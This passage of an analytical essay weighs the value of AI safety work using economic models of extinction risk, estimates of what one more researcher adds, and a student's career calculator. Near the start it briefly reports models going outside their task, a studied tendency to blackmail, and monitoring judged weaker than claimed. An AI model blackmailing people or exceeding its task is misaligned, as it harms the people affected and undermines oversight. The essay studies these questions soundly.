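| Value of the work if it halves the risk | 0.05 | 5 |
| Observer's belief that the work helps, after no catastrophe | 50.01% | 51.4% |

The observer learns almost nothing from the limited model, because it would almost certainly have caused no catastrophe whether or not the safety work helps. Even the capable model provides only slight evidence. After ten capable models in a row without a catastrophe, each with an independent 10 percent risk, the observer would be only 63 percent confident that the work helps.

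The same safety work is also worth a hundred times as much with the capable model. So if METR is right, alignment training has probably done little to prevent a catastrophe so far, but it could do much more once models are capable enough to cause one, provided the methods keep working. Kutasov and colleagues say that a tendency to blackmail doesn't pose a catastrophic risk at current levels of capability, and that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on larger models.

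Smaller failures provide better evidence because they happen often enough to count. Mythos 5 went outside its task in about a fifth of the institute's runs. If a new kind of training halved that rate, about 200 runs with the training and 200 without it would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would still have to judge whether training that prevents small failures also prevents catastrophic ones. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control.

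Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the August report. After seeing those examples, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

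## What do published estimates credit to safety work?

Experiments can show that a kind of training makes a model behave better, but nobody has measured how much safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who wants to estimate the value of safety work has to assume a figure for that reduction or leave it out.

### What removing the risk is worth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, leave it out. They ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth. In their main example, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without advanced AI. With it, consumption either grows by 30 percent a year for ever or everyone dies at once. The planner should be indifferent when:

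Highest acceptable risk = 1 − (value of the future without advanced AI ÷ value of the future with safe AI)

The value of a future is the well-being people get from consumption, discounted by 3 percent a year. Well-being depends on C, which is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives:

Well-being = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

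At θ = 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which can rise without limit. If θ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit. Growiec and Prettner consider θ = 1.5 realistic.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk | World without advanced AI, if safe AI is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 99.72 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 99.999 |

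The 0.28 percent figure is for deciding whether humanity should build AI. Its baseline is a world without AI, and the calculation leaves out safety work. At θ = 1.5, if a world where AI goes well is worth 100, a world without AI is already worth 99.72, so AI going well adds only 0.28. On the same scale, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 1. If safety work cut the risk by even half a point, it would be worth 0.5, so crediting it with the whole 0.28 upside would undervalue it.

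The acceptable risk is so small because, in the model, people are already nearly as well off as they could ever be. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which provides 99.5 percent of maximum well-being at θ = 1.5. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of 6.2 percent.

Growiec and Prettner then assume that nobody can stop AI and ask what share of consumption people would give up each year to make it safe. They use θ = 1 because at higher values people would give up almost everything. To avoid a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and another 1 percent risk 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the figure is 25 percent.

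Giving up a quarter of consumption would leave people about a year behind where they would otherwise have been, because the payments begin only once AI has taken over and the economy is growing by 30 percent a year.

The 25 percent is the value of removing both risks completely. If safety work removed a tenth of the expected loss, it would be worth about 2.8 percent of consumption a year. Growiec and Prettner compare their results with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal". They may well be right, but to establish this they would need to show what more money could achieve.

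### What the money might buy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones includes this missing step in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He uses the same $10 million value of a life as MacAskill, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per person. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

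Jones then has to say what the spending does. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable half. If X is total spending in years of GDP:

Remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^X

Spending a year's GDP on safety lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones counts only people alive today and leaves out AI's benefits to them, so his estimate of the value of safety doesn't include the value of AI itself. The estimate covers all safety spending together, compared with none.

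He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports his overall conclusion as spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

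The 15.8 percent doesn't fit Jones's own valuation, though. Over ten years, that spending adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. Jones treats half of the risk as removable and values removing all of that half at 0.6 years of GDP, so his best policy costs more than twice that amount. The policy also removes only two thirds of the removable risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP. The equations seem to count ten years of spending as if it were one.

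If we count the full cost and keep Jones's other assumptions, the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. His broader conclusion can still hold with less cautious inputs. In a survey he cites, AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a 5 percent risk, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8.3 percent of GDP a year. At a 1 percent risk, it supports spending 2.7 percent of GDP a year if we also give modest weight to future generations, as Jones does in one variation.

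Jones used the same equations in slides from August 2025, but concluded more modestly that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion. Even that conclusion depends on what the first few billion dollars achieve. On his curve, the hundred-billionth dollar achieves almost as much as the first. Safety funding is about $1.85 billion a year. Doubling it for ten years would cost another $18.5 billion, and on his curve the resulting safety would be worth about $8 billion to Americans.

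People who estimate the value of careers in AI safety often assume instead that each doubling of effort, whatever its starting level, removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk. The same $18.5 billion would then cut a 1 percent risk by 0.05 percentage points, worth about $1.9 trillion to Americans, or about 240 times the value on Jones's curve. The results differ so much because the field is tiny compared with GDP, and on Jones's curve doubling a tiny amount achieves almost nothing.

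The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) used Jones's figure to argue that AI safety should get over a thousand times more money. A commenter who hadn't read the paper asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed each dollar would buy, and noted that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it.

In a related criticism, Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* questioned whether spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. A safety rule that delays AI by a year also loses a year of AI's benefits, and Jones's model leaves out that loss.

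Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest much more but notes that Jones doesn't say who would spend the money. She suggests that each national government could pay on behalf of its citizens. Each government would then need a baseline that includes other governments' spending, because its own would add to theirs.

In Gan's model of a single company, reducing risk requires a far smaller sacrifice than in Jones's model. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the AI services they would otherwise have received over 18 months, or about two months' worth, and the risk falls from 25 to 14 percent. In Jones's baseline case, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Gan starts with much more risk to remove and some safety work already under way, but the results differ mainly because the two economists make different assumptions about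 how productive safety work is.

### The average researcher and the next one

Economists usually value the whole problem or the whole field, but someone choosing a career needs to know what one more person would add. A 2022 estimate on an online forum multiplied the chance that AI would be misaligned by default by the chance that the research community would then avert disaster (for example, 10 percent), divided the result by the expected number of researchers, and multiplied it by the number of lives at stake. The author tried several sets of opinions and concluded that safety work looked hugely valuable unless someone was confident of several sceptical claims at once.

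Dividing by the number of researchers gives the average contribution, and a reader pointed out that the next person probably adds less. If 1,000 people have a 10 percent chance of averting disaster, 500 people probably have much more than a 5 percent chance, because they would work on the most promising ideas first. The author added a correction based on how much the field would achieve at half its size. It corresponds to a curve of this form, where N is the number of researchers:

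Chance of averting disaster = A × (1 − e^(−kN))

A is the most that any number of researchers could achieve, and k sets how quickly the curve flattens. The table applies the curve to a field of 1,000 people with a 10 percent chance of success, so the average contribution per person is always 0.01 percentage points.

| Share of the effect that half the field would achieve | Added by the next researcher | Compared with the average |
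|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0100 points | 100% |
| 60% | 0.0065 points | 65% |
| 70% | 0.0038 points | 38% |
| 90% | 0.0005 points | 5% |

The correction can be small or enormous, and we have to guess the values in the first column. Someone who thinks a few brilliant people do nearly all the useful work might expect half the field to achieve 90 percent of the effect, if the best people stayed. The next ordinary researcher would then add a twentieth as much as the average researcher.

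The next researcher can also add more than the average, which this curve can't represent. This happens when half the field would achieve less than half as much, perhaps because research needs teams of a certain size. One participant in the discussion imagined a researcher a hundred times better than everyone else, who couldn't solve the problem alone but might with a whole organisation. The same is true of an agreement that works only once enough companies sign. New research may also be more useful than the average of past research, because much of that work came before there were powerful models to study.

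Individual contributions also vary. The 2022 author argued that newcomers who know nothing about their own ability should expect to contribute the mean rather than the median, which is lower because a few people contribute so much. Newcomers who later learn that they aren't among those few should lower their estimate, and might do more good elsewhere.

### A calculator for one career

In 2026 a university student deciding between safety research and starting a company posted a calculator that builds in several of these discounts. After publication, a forecaster pointed out that the student had attributed a 0.75 percent risk of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose actual estimate, from 2022, was 25 percent. The student then stood by the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The calculator is still useful for that, because it sets out each step:

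1. AI has a 0.75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. Each doubling of all the safety research done so far removes 5 percent of that risk.
3. A new graduate works for 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrives. Beginners do 0.3 times as much as an average researcher for two years and 0.7 times as much for the next two, so the graduate adds about 1.7 years of average work to the field's 15,000.
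4. Only 30 percent of that work wouldn't have happened otherwise, because someone else might have taken the job.
5. A catastrophe would cost about 90 billion lives, including those of future generations.
6. Donors can save a life through global health charities for about $4,000.

The 0.3 in the third step comes from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15 percent of the output. The 30 percent in the fourth step is a guess.

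Multiplying these figures gives about 1,650 lives, which would cost $6.6 million to save by donating. The student reported $13.6 million, which would fit if each doubling removed 10 percent of the risk, so the spreadsheet may not have used the 5 percent given in the explanation.

The calculator also raises the cost of saving a life to $5,400, because the student reasoned that donations achieve less if advanced AI will end poverty and malaria in a few years and save the same children anyway. But a cure in 2033 can't help a child who dies in 2027. A child who survives until 2033 could live far longer thanks to AI, so the prospect of good AI may be a reason to value the donation more.

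Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the $6.6 million figure depends on the baseline and the other inputs. The new values are illustrative, except for the 25 percent risk.

| Change | Lives saved | Equivalent donations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,650 | $6.6 million |
| Someone equally good would always take the job | 0 | $0 |
| Nobody else would take the job | 5,500 | $22 million |
| AI agents add 150,000 years of average research | 150 | $0.6 million |
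| Only people alive today count | 150 | $0.6 million |
| The risk of catastrophe is 25% | 55,000 | $220 million |

The row with AI agents is a baseline that could be left out of a career estimate in 2022 but has to be included now. It is based on the assumption that the agents' work is interchangeable with human work. That is less true of problems without a clear test, so a graduate who works on them would lose less of the $6.6 million.

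Commenters also asked why the calculator compares research with global health donations when the student could donate to AI safety. After the discount for being replaceable, the career adds about half a year of average research. If $200,000 paid for a year of research that wouldn't otherwise happen, a donation of about $100,000 would add the same amount. The career is therefore equivalent to donating $6.6 million for malaria nets, but only about $100,000 in grants to other researchers. Both figures can be right, but the smaller one is more useful to someone who already believes in safety work and is deciding whether to do it or fund it.

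The most serious objection was that safety research may increase the risk, for example by making AI easier to sell. If there is a 10 percent chance that each doubling raises the risk by 5 percent instead of lowering it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls by a fifth. One critic thought adjusting the number missed the point, and that nobody should start a safety career without a theory of why past work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. Working out such a theory seems a better use of a student's time than refining the spreadsheet, since the chance of doing harm depends heavily on which project the student chooses.

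### Which inputs matter most

The largest source of disagreement is how much extra safety work changes the risk, which is also the input with the least evidence. With two reasonable-looking curves, the estimated value of the same $18.5 billion differs by a factor of 240, and the true effect could be zero or negative. The figure of 5 percent per doubling began as a forum commenter's suggestion of 5 to 10 percent, and Jones chose his figures as a plausible starting point.

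The next factor is the size of the risk, which people can at least debate using forecasts and surveys. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while specialists put it at 3 percent. The 25 percent that the student should have used is 66 times the lower figure, and most of the published estimates of safety work's value rise in proportion to the risk.

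The choice of whose lives to count makes an elevenfold difference to the calculator's result. The difference is far larger if we include everyone who might live over billions of years, whom Bostrom's 2026 timing model leaves out. This choice ranks lower because counting more people raises the value of preventing any kind of extinction, so we can't use it to show that AI safety is a better choice than preventing pandemics. It matters more when comparing AI safety with malaria nets.

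The value of a single career can depend as much on how much work others will do as on who counts, especially now that AI agents do research. The discounts for inexperience and replaceability are smaller. In the calculator, inexperience cuts the value by a factor of about two and replaceability by about three, though a graduate adds nothing if the job would certainly have gone to someone equally good.

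How much AI would speed up the economy matters least for valuing safety work. Jones gets his results without counting any of AI's benefits. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with θ = 1 and a 3 percent discount rate, people would pay 71 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction if growth under safe AI were 5 percent a year, and 91 percent if it were 40 percent. The same increase in growth raises the risk they would accept to have AI at all from 9 to 53 percent.
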